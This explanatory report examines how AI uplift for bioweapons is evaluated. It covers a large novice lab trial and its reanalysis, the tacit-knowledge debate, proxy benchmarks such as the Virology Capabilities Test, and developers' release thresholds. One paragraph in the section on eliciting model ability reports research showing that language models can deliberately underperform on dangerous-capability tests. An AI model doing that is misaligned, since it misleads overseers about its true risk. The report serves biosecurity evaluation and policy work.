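Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write instructions for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A novice might still fail to follow those instructions. Hong and colleagues list the institute's report among the few public studies with hands-on laboratory work, and describe all of these studies as small pilots, short, or both.

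The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger. They ran it in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, where 77 could use the web and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the web. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

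The five tasks resembled steps in making a virus, but the only virus anyone produced was harmless. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three.

| Task | Difference with models, in percentage points | Ratio of success rates | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
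|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring genetic material | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three central tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The cell task came closest, with 68.8% of people succeeding with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). People with models also finished it about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of all participants, because whether people dropped out may have depended partly on how well their work was going.

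#### How much the null result rules out

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the central tasks without models and 40.4% with them. Biologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% without models and 27% with them. The true rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

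Suppose someone thought before the trial that models were equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. A non-significant result has a 64% probability if models double the odds and about a 95% probability if they have no effect. After learning only that the result was not significant, this person should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40%. The trial is much better evidence against the very large effect its designers expected, which it had a 90% chance of detecting if their assumptions were right.

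Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they designed after the trial. They estimate that access to models would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is a prediction for a similar task outside the trial. In the trial itself, fewer participants completed the central tasks with model access than without it. The same analysis gives a factor of 1.32 for completing those tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, though an improvement is more likely than not.

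The upper limit of 2.62 is below the roughly 3.4-fold increase in accuracy that models produced in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the larger uplift on the computer-based tasks. The participants and tasks differed, but the gap is also consistent with models helping more with answering questions about laboratory work than with doing it.

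Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people reached the step with models than without. The researchers estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. This might mean that more people with models would have finished in a longer trial. But models may mostly help with the easier early steps, in which case people with models would have stayed stuck at the same hard steps as people without them.

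Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models lost confidence that the models were helping, while participants without them grew more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Among participants with models, those who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Forty percent of this group never showed a model a picture, although pictures could have helped it spot a problem. The four-hour course before the trial may not have taught participants enough to use the models to their full ability.

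The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt would be, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The limits on working hours, home study and outside advice made it harder in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, provided part of the money and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that funders were consulted on aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

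### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle, since participants with excellent models still failed. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the chat logs and laboratory notebooks of participants who had models to find out where those participants went wrong in one of the tasks, assembling DNA.

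Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and decide how to join them. Someone can do this part entirely at a computer, so a model ought to be good at it. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people made the right product, which suggested that most of them had failed at the bench.

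However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including some wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people actually used in their last attempt, they found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces. Another four had the right pieces but an unsuitable way of joining them. Only 29 had reached the hands-on step with a choice that could have worked. The success rate at that step therefore looks quite different:

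- on the original count: 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%
- on the new count: 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

Rodriguez and colleagues give 41% as the upper limit for the rate, because people who chose badly might also have failed at the bench. By a rough calculation, if better advice had led all 60 people to a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the model arm, compared with the 18% who succeeded using only the web. The real figure would probably be lower, since people who choose well may also be more careful in the lab.

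The reanalysis covers only people with models, so it does not show whether people using the web chose any better. By the original count, both groups requested correct materials at similar rates. Bad advice can therefore explain why the models didn't help, but it remains unclear whether participants would have done better to ignore them. Even among the 29 who made a workable choice, 17 still failed.

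Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the 2025 models' serious mistakes, and cope better with badly written questions. They infer that a new trial might find more uplift. Joe Torres, a senior researcher on the original trial, similarly told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but only laboratory tests with people can show how much that affects what they achieve.

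Active Site has scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Its results will have the same timing problem as the first trial's results, which took six months to publish. In those six months, companies released four new frontier models with better biological abilities.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

These arguments reflect a disagreement about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to convey in text. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices, they will fail even with perfect instructions, and a test of access to information will be a poor measure of danger. Information matters much more if novices can pick up the necessary skills quickly.

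#### The case that skill is the main barrier

The Active Site trial is strong evidence for this view, however one interprets the comparison between its arms. More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the central tasks, even though they had eight weeks, a proper laboratory and all the materials. An attacker would first have to find a laboratory and materials. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, argues that putting genetic material into cells does not reliably produce a virus, and that people cannot learn from a textbook how to work out why an experiment failed.

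Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, adds that a person who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. This fits well with the DNA task, where many people carried wrong choices through to their lab work, and with the confident wrong answers in the Scale AI and SecureBio study.

History also gives some support. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon, with a median of zero deaths. But such attacks may be rare because few people want to carry them out or because the police stop them early, so the number of attacks does not measure how hard the laboratory work is.

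#### The case that the barrier is low

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure and recognise common problems takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, or to work out why an experiment has failed for an undocumented reason, can take years. Jia and colleagues accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier to novices, but claim that the simplest route to causing harm does not need it.

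They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that thousands of school and university students enter a yearly genetic engineering competition. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills. But most of these students had teachers, so this is weaker evidence that someone could learn them alone and in secret.

The Active Site trial provides better evidence on that point. More than half the people with only the web grew cells successfully, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Nine of the 153 participants completed all three central tasks, five of them without any AI. Luca Righetti, another senior researcher on the trial, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices managed to make a virus. An attacker needs only one success and may have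 more time than the trial's eight weeks.

Both sides accept that simple skills are learnable and that expert judgement takes years. They disagree about whether the easiest dangerous project requires expert judgement, and there is very little public evidence on this. Publicly disclosed experiments have not shown whether AI can help people make real pathogens, which may be harder to work with than the harmless virus in the trial. No study has tested whether AI could help someone sustain production long enough to make a weapon. Testing this by making the parts of a biological weapon would probably break the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. SecureBio staff worked on both the reanalysis and the article by Jia and colleagues, and the organisation also develops biology tests for AI models. It would therefore be useful for an unconnected team to examine the same notebooks.

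#### What a test of access can say about danger

Neither side's position makes information irrelevant. In the simplest case, an attacker needs a workable plan and the ability to carry it out:

chance of success = chance of a workable plan × chance of carrying it out

Suppose that 10% of novices can find a workable plan on the web and 2% of those can carry it out, so two in a thousand succeed. If a model doubles the share with a workable plan to 20%, four in a thousand succeed. Harder laboratory work would lower both numbers, but the model would still double the number who succeed, as long as the people it helps are as capable in the laboratory as those who can find a plan on the web.

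How well people already do at the first step limits the benefit of a model's advice. If 80% of novices could find a workable plan without a model, even perfect advice would increase the number of successes by only a quarter. In the DNA task, 29 of the 60 people who requested materials made a workable choice (48%), and 12 of those 29 succeeded at the bench (41%). Perfect advice could have roughly doubled the number of successes, and perfect bench skills would have raised it by a factor of about 2.4. On these figures, lack of information and lack of skill were nearly equal obstacles.

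A test of access such as OpenAI's measures only the first of the two chances. If it shows uplift, a developer learns that more people can find a workable plan, but not how many could carry it out. A result of no uplift is reassuring only if the model also can't help people carry out the plan. The Active Site trial gives a reason to doubt that, because its most promising result was in growing cells, which is mostly manual work. Participants found it easy to get step-by-step instructions for that task. A test that ends with a written answer could miss this kind of help.

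The same calculation suggests that trained biologists may matter more than novices. Someone who can already do the laboratory work is much more likely to carry out a plan successfully, so the same improvement in planning produces many more successes. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a London think tank, also thinks that people with advanced degrees might gain more from a model. Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists offer some support, although every plan the biologists wrote with its models still contained critical errors. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of biology benefited more, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice, so their trial could not test whether experienced biologists would. Torres says the field still lacks good data on whether AI gives the most help to experienced biologists or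 to people who are unusually good at using AI.

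## Tests of the model alone as substitutes for human trials

Human trials such as the one at Active Site take too long for most release decisions. Developers therefore rely mostly on proxy tests, in which they test the model alone and use its score in place of a human trial. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation got access to the model on 26 October, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. That was too little time to recruit, train and supervise a group of novices.

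Human trials are also expensive. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) proposes an ideal version that would give each novice $50,000, perhaps three months and a garage-style laboratory in which to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. With 153 participants, as in the Active Site trial, the grants alone would cost about $7.7 million. A trial may also teach hazardous information to everyone who takes part, while a set of questions exposes only the people who write, check and answer it. Once the questions exist, a developer can test every new model with them in a few hours or days.

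### Four kinds of proxy test

The most common tests of a model alone are question sets that are marked automatically. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers for the research organisation Epoch AI and found that such sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The sets vary widely in difficulty. Ho and Berg thought that many questions in one popular set, WMDP, resembled a science quiz. By contrast, SecureBio has a set of 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

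Other tests, such as ProtocolQA, concern troubleshooting. Its question writers introduced errors into published laboratory procedures or removed details, and the model has to work out what went wrong. This is closer to laboratory work than recalling facts is, because experiments often fail at first. But as Ho and Berg point out, a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. Results can also differ between tests of apparently similar skills. The developer of BioLP-bench, another troubleshooting test, commented on one of Righetti's articles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA, but 7% and 17% on BioLP-bench. The models look about equal on ProtocolQA, but GPT-4o did more than twice as well on BioLP-bench.

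In long written tasks, the model produces a whole plan or procedure, and a marker compares it with a list of required points. Expert marking is slow, so Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at RAND had a second language model do it. Their paper, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, found that a model could give relevant instructions for common laboratory procedures, but they wanted a more rigorous study of the automatic marker's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions. A more direct check, which takes much longer than marking, is to follow the instructions in a laboratory. SecureBio's team has done this with AI-written procedures, according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by one of its evaluators.

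In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to work through many steps by itself. In one of SecureBio's tasks, the model writes a program for a robot that handles liquids. In another, it has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the papers that describe it. A safeguards-off variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on the rebuilding task, depending on the tool, and in some cases beat the published results.

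### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in a virology laboratory. Ho and Berg considered it much more informative about biological risk than the other common question sets. The question writers wanted questions that mattered in practice and that nobody could answer by finding a web page. They concentrated on methods that could serve both research and misuse, and left out openly hazardous material. The questions then went through extensive review. Many depend on tacit knowledge. A written test can cover what experts know but rarely write down, but it can't test manual skill.

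An answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement in a list and no false ones. Experts with internet access averaged about 22%, even though they answered only questions in their own specialities.

| Model | When tested or reported | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | late 2026 | about 61% |

The score for GPT-6.2 Astra excludes questions it refused to answer, but GPT-5.5, which refused none, had already outscored every expert who took the test. All-or-nothing scoring again exaggerates the gap. If a question has five statements and mistakes are independent, scores of 22% and 61% correspond to judging about 74% and 91% of single statements correctly, which is still a large lead.

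Unlike the GPT-4 study, the VCT has no treatment or control arm. It compares a model working alone with an expert who has the internet, so it shows whether the model outperforms the expert, but not how much the model would help a novice who already has internet access.

A model could therefore fall short of the experts and still provide a lot of uplift. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet scored about 5% on the VCT. A model that scored 15% would be well below the experts, but a novice who copied its answers would triple their score. A model could also outscore the experts and provide little uplift, because VCT questions describe the problem in an expert's words, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice what matters and describe it to the model.

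### What a low score can rule out

Ruling out a capability threshold means showing that a model is too weak to have reached it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies the underlying premise that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it does not show in tests.

Righetti (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* that such an argument requires a test that is clearly easier than the dangerous task and a model that clearly fails it. He applied these conditions to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had concluded that the model could not give novices meaningful help to create a threat, because creating one took hands-on skills that its models could not replace. The company was still developing a laboratory test and meanwhile relied on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

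| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Does it support ruling out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | about 79% | No, because the model did as well as the experts |
| Troubleshooting and tacit knowledge | 69% | not published | Unclear, because there is no score to compare it with |
| Planning how to copy and join DNA | 39% | 60% | Only weakly, because the test may be harder than the dangerous task |

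The scores on the second and third tests come from a near-final version of the model. The third test is the only one on which the model clearly did worse than the experts, but it was designed to show whether a model could help professional biologists with new research. A model that fails it may still help a novice with something simpler. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview had reached OpenAI's threshold, and doubted that OpenAI could. He also disclosed that his employer, Open Philanthropy, had funded two of the three tests.

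A developer learns much less from a high score than from a low one, as Karnofsky also argued. Righetti called this a "weird one-directionality". To see how it arises, suppose that one model in five is dangerous and that 98% of dangerous models would pass a certain test. The table shows how likely a model is to be dangerous if it passes or fails, depending on how many harmless models also pass.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
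|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 33% |
| 95% | 9% | 20.5% |

When half of the harmless models pass, a fail is very reassuring. A pass is a reason to worry, but the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. When nearly all harmless models pass, a pass barely changes the chance of danger from the 20% it was before the test.

### When every model passes

Researchers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that the results are no longer very informative. They use the word in two senses, which led to a disagreement over the VCT. Anthropic called the VCT saturated in 2025 because a model had exceeded the expert score. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best model scored only 43.8% and had plenty of room to improve.

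Each position makes sense for a different use of the test. A developer who wants to rule out dangerous help needs a model to fail clearly, and no leading model has done that on the VCT since at least 2025. A tripwire at the expert score would now trigger for every new flagship model, including those that add no risk. But a developer who only wants to compare the strength of two models can still use the VCT, because scores are well below 100%.

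Even that use has limits. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT. For a score of 61% on 322 questions, the standard error, which is the typical amount by which the score would change with a different set of similar questions, is:

√(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 322) ≈ 2.7 points

Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than this figure suggests, but three points is still a small difference. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better on one of SecureBio's other question sets and worse on two. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and found no distinct increase in biological ability.

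An average score can also hide differences between models, because easy questions dilute the hard ones. Suppose two models both answer all 80 easy questions in a test correctly, but one answers 4 of the 20 hard questions and the other answers 12. Their overall scores are 84% and 92%, although the second model answered three times as many hard questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences with item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. Many tasks no longer gave useful information, but a group of harder ones still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk.

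Developers can therefore keep a test useful for longer by adding harder questions. But hard questions are difficult to mark because experts disagree about the answers. Righetti cited a review of MMLU, an older general test, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions. Harder questions also don't make a pass easier to interpret. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti warned that companies would keep replacing tests as models passed them, until models matched experts on every test available and decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. He proposed something similar to Karnofsky's limit eval, in which experts would agree in advance on a test hard enough that a pass would justify action, then work backwards to a practical test.

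### Models alone and novices with models

Proxy tests rely on the assumption that a model's own score is a reasonable guide to what a person could do with it. Zhang and colleagues could check this because they gave the same question sets to models alone and to novices using models.

| Question set | Model alone | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 49.2% | 25.3% |
| LAB-Bench, on general biology research | 60.5% | 42.2% |
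| Practical work with human pathogens | 41.1% (average of the models) | 41.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on many academic subjects | 21.1% (best model) | 27.8% |

On most of the sets, the best model alone did better than the novices who used models. The gap was widest in molecular biology, where the novices got only about half the model's score. The model also beat the experts on that set, but the novices did not. A developer who had only the model's score would have overestimated what novices could do with the model.

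Some novices may have lost points by overruling good advice. In the study, 83.1% of participants with models tried to check the answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues could pick the best model after seeing the scores, while a novice had to guess which to trust. A novice who learned to copy the best model's answers could close much of the gap without any improvement in the models. So a score that overstates the help people get today may still indicate how much help they could get next year.

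When developers use a test of the model alone to rule out risk, underestimating how much the model helps people is more dangerous than overestimating it. A developer might release a model because it failed the test, even though people could do well with its help. The results on Humanity's Last Exam seem to show this, but they are weak evidence. The set had only 18 questions, so a score of 27.8% equals five correct answers, and the best model's score equals slightly under four. A few participants had also found the questions online.

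Righetti gives a more striking case from OpenAI's own reports. On a set of long biological questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o alone apparently scored close to 0%. A person using the model can divide a problem into parts, notice that an answer makes no sense and ask again. Righetti combined these numbers from several documents, and OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between them, so the real gap could be smaller. If the numbers are even roughly right, a low score for a model alone does not rule out uplift.

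### Bringing out a model's full ability

Whether a test can rule out danger also depends on how well testers elicit the model's abilities. In the invented example, 98% of dangerous models passed the test. If poor prompting or missing tools reduced that to 70%, and half the harmless models still passed, a model that failed the test would have a 13% chance of being dangerous, up from 1%.

The experts who took the DNA planning test had specialised software, but o1-preview did not. The US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software and found no clear effect on this test, although the software improved their results on another biology task. Tools have had a much larger effect in cybersecurity. Several months after the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a team at Google gave the model debugging tools and raised its scores on one set of tasks from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%. A developer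 can allow for such later improvements by forecasting them, as Anthropic did for Claude 3. None of Anthropic's hard tests had triggered, but it estimated a 30% chance that at least one would do so within three months.

Further training can also raise a score. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that developers underestimate risk because they rarely test versions specially trained for a dangerous task. It reports that only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and that there was limited evidence it was doing so. Testing them matters most when attackers could do the training themselves, as they can with published weights.

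Refusals make scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 35% of the questions and answers 70% of the others correctly. Its score is 45.5% if refusals count as wrong answers, and 70% if the testers exclude them. Its real ability could be anywhere from 45.5% to 80.5%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered. The refused questions are also likely to be the more dangerous ones, so the rest may not be typical. In April 2026, SecureBio found that only two models had beaten GPT-5.5 on its test about human pathogens. One had refused 35% of the questions and the other more than 90%.

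A safeguards-off variant largely removes this problem, but the testers still have to use it well. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether such a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with ideas for new threats. They found it weak at this, according to passages of OpenAI's safety report quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). But OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge would. The result gives some reassurance about that kind of attacker, but much less about a skilled one.

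Leaked questions can raise scores. If a model saw the answers during training or can find them online, a high score may not reflect skill. Developers therefore keep some questions private or write new ones. SecureBio has made a version of the VCT that is harder to answer using shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. This suggests that the shortcuts SecureBio removed explain little of the model's original score.

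A model might also recognise a test and give worse answers than it could. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can underperform selectively on tests of dangerous abilities. Underperforming can only lower a score, so it is no reason to doubt the high scores on the VCT, but it could weaken any argument that a model is safe because it failed a harder test.

### What critics want and what developers concede

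Ho and Berg complained mainly that outsiders often cannot tell what a test measured. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a trial of written plans, it set a level of concern at five times the internet-only score of 25%, which is 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of the scale, and if the scale stopped at 100%, no result could have reached that level. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy prevents information hazards, but publishing a scale's range would not help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic still published more than its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear thresholds for individual tests, and four other developers had apparently published no biological test results.

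They also argued that the tests barely covered two obstacles that sceptics emphasise, manual laboratory skill and access to a laboratory. They thought the results made dangerous help plausible but were not strong evidence of it, and that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. They suggested running laboratory trials regularly, such as every six months, instead of for every release. Between trials, proxy tests would only have to show whether a model had changed enough to make the last trial's results out of date.

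Developers have conceded much of this in their own reports. Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. OpenAI had described the question sets it used for o1-preview as an early indicator while it worked on laboratory tests with Los Alamos. These statements support the critics' account of what the tests can show, but they don't address the complaint about missing details.

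The review *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) focuses on how far test scores are from an estimate of real-world risk. Newer tests reduce that distance somewhat. In one that OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments, so it cannot have memorised the answers. But OpenAI had only 21 such results, too few to detect a modest improvement.

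In another new test, the model carries out several weeks of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. It has to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without human guidance. This covers far more of the work than a question set does, but the simulated laboratory is advanced and well equipped, and few novices could use one like it. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying that it does not yet have a threshold for "concerning uplift" on this test, so the test cannot yet serve as a tripwire.

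## How a result becomes a release decision

Every AI company bases its release decisions on more than a single score. Its experts interpret the score along with other evidence and decide whether the model has reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold. If so, the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards, and senior staff decide whether those safeguards are good enough to release the model. Two companies could get the same test result and make different decisions, because they define their thresholds differently and want different amounts of evidence before they act.

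### The steps between a test and a release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes these steps in the most detail. Before Google DeepMind first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it runs early warning evaluations, giving the model extra tools and computing power to show what other people could build with it. It compares the results with an "alert threshold", a tripwire set low enough to catch a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment.

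If a model reaches the alert threshold, experts estimate how close it is to the dangerous level and plan a response, usually adding safeguards. If they think the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may change the alert threshold instead. Staff then assess the risk that would remain with the safeguards in place. For a model at the dangerous level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the release would be acceptably safe. An internal body has to accept all of this before the release.

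Google DeepMind fully assesses a later version of a model only if it is more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Staff judge this partly from the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, so they often use simple tests to decide whether to run the full assessment.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has done its main risk assessments on a schedule rather than for each release. It publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. Company specialists write the report and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. The board normally learns of the decision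 afterwards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the next threshold, Critical, the policy also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

### Who is helped, to do what, compared with what

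The three companies' biological thresholds look similar at first, but they differ on all three of these points.

| Threshold | Who is helped | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in science | Make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not specified |
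| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | Develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |

Anthropic's wording comes from the July 2026 version of its policy, which doesn't use the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for its two thresholds, although accounts of its model assessments do. OpenAI's wording, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, dates from April 2025 and may change in the revision the company announced in August 2026.

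OpenAI's threshold is the easiest of the four to reach in one respect, because it only requires that a novice could create a known threat. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also requires that the person could use the weapon and that it could cause a catastrophe. A model would reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's if it could guide a novice through making a small amount of something dangerous, but not through producing or releasing enough to hurt many people.

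Google DeepMind describes the people it worries about by their resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic describe novices by their training. A professional biologist with little money would count under Google's wording but is not the person OpenAI's High threshold or Anthropic's first threshold describes. This matters because skilled people may be able to do the most with a model's advice. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons does cover skilled people, describing a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes, and a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of the COVID-19 pandemic.

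By using expected harm, Google DeepMind also makes its threshold depend on more than the model's ability. In an invented example, a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 2 in 10,000:

0.0002 × 1,000,000 = 200 expected deaths a year

If only a tenth as many people wanted to carry out such an attack, the figure would be 20, even though the model's test scores would be the same. Google estimates such quantities from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or experimental data. The company uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention, which seems sensible for numbers this rough.

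OpenAI's threshold doesn't require an estimate of how many people would attack, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, 0.01% is 100 people. No trial could test for that figure, because it would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, so a company that adopted it would have to rely on indirect evidence. If the threshold instead meant all novices, a company could wait to act until its models were extraordinarily good teachers.

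The difference between the companies' baselines probably matters less for now. GPT-4 was one of the best models of 2023, so any help it gave counts towards OpenAI's threshold but is part of the baseline for Anthropic's threshold on novel weapons. If GPT-4's uplift was as mild as OpenAI's study suggested, the two baselines differ only slightly.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower, "tracked" level for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. A model at this level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but not a safety case. The company therefore has a response for models that fall short of its main threshold, so an error in placing that threshold matters less.

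### Claude Opus 4 and the planning trial

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows what can happen when the tests don't give a clear answer. The company groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Before Claude Opus 4, it had released every model under ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the next level, ASL-3, as a stronger defence against misuse and theft, suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers.

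Anthropic tested the model with long written virology tasks, virology questions with images, knowledge questions and red-teaming by experts. It also ran a trial with human participants, recruited through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control arm had only basic internet resources, while the treatment arm could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

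The institute compared seven companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. It apparently left out OpenAI's older GPT-4 study. Anthropic deserves credit for running the trial, but the arms were very small. For nine people per arm, the smallest effect that one test could detect with 80% power is:

(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.17 standard deviations

The average person with Claude would have to do better than about 88% of the people without it. OpenAI's study, with about 25 people in each group, could detect a considerably smaller effect.

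Anthropic expressed uplift as a ratio of average scores, and its level of concern was the fivefold increase that Ho and Berg questioned. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on a scale that stopped at 100%, so the highest possible ratio was 4. Stricter marking might have lowered the group's score to 15%, raising the limit to 6.7. A company that sets a trigger as a ratio should therefore check that the control group's score is low enough for a model to reach the trigger.

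A ratio from such a small trial is also imprecise. Suppose the control arm averages 25% and the treatment arm 50%, with nine people in each and a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured ratio is 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.6, so the true uplift could be anywhere from slight to almost as large as the scale allows.

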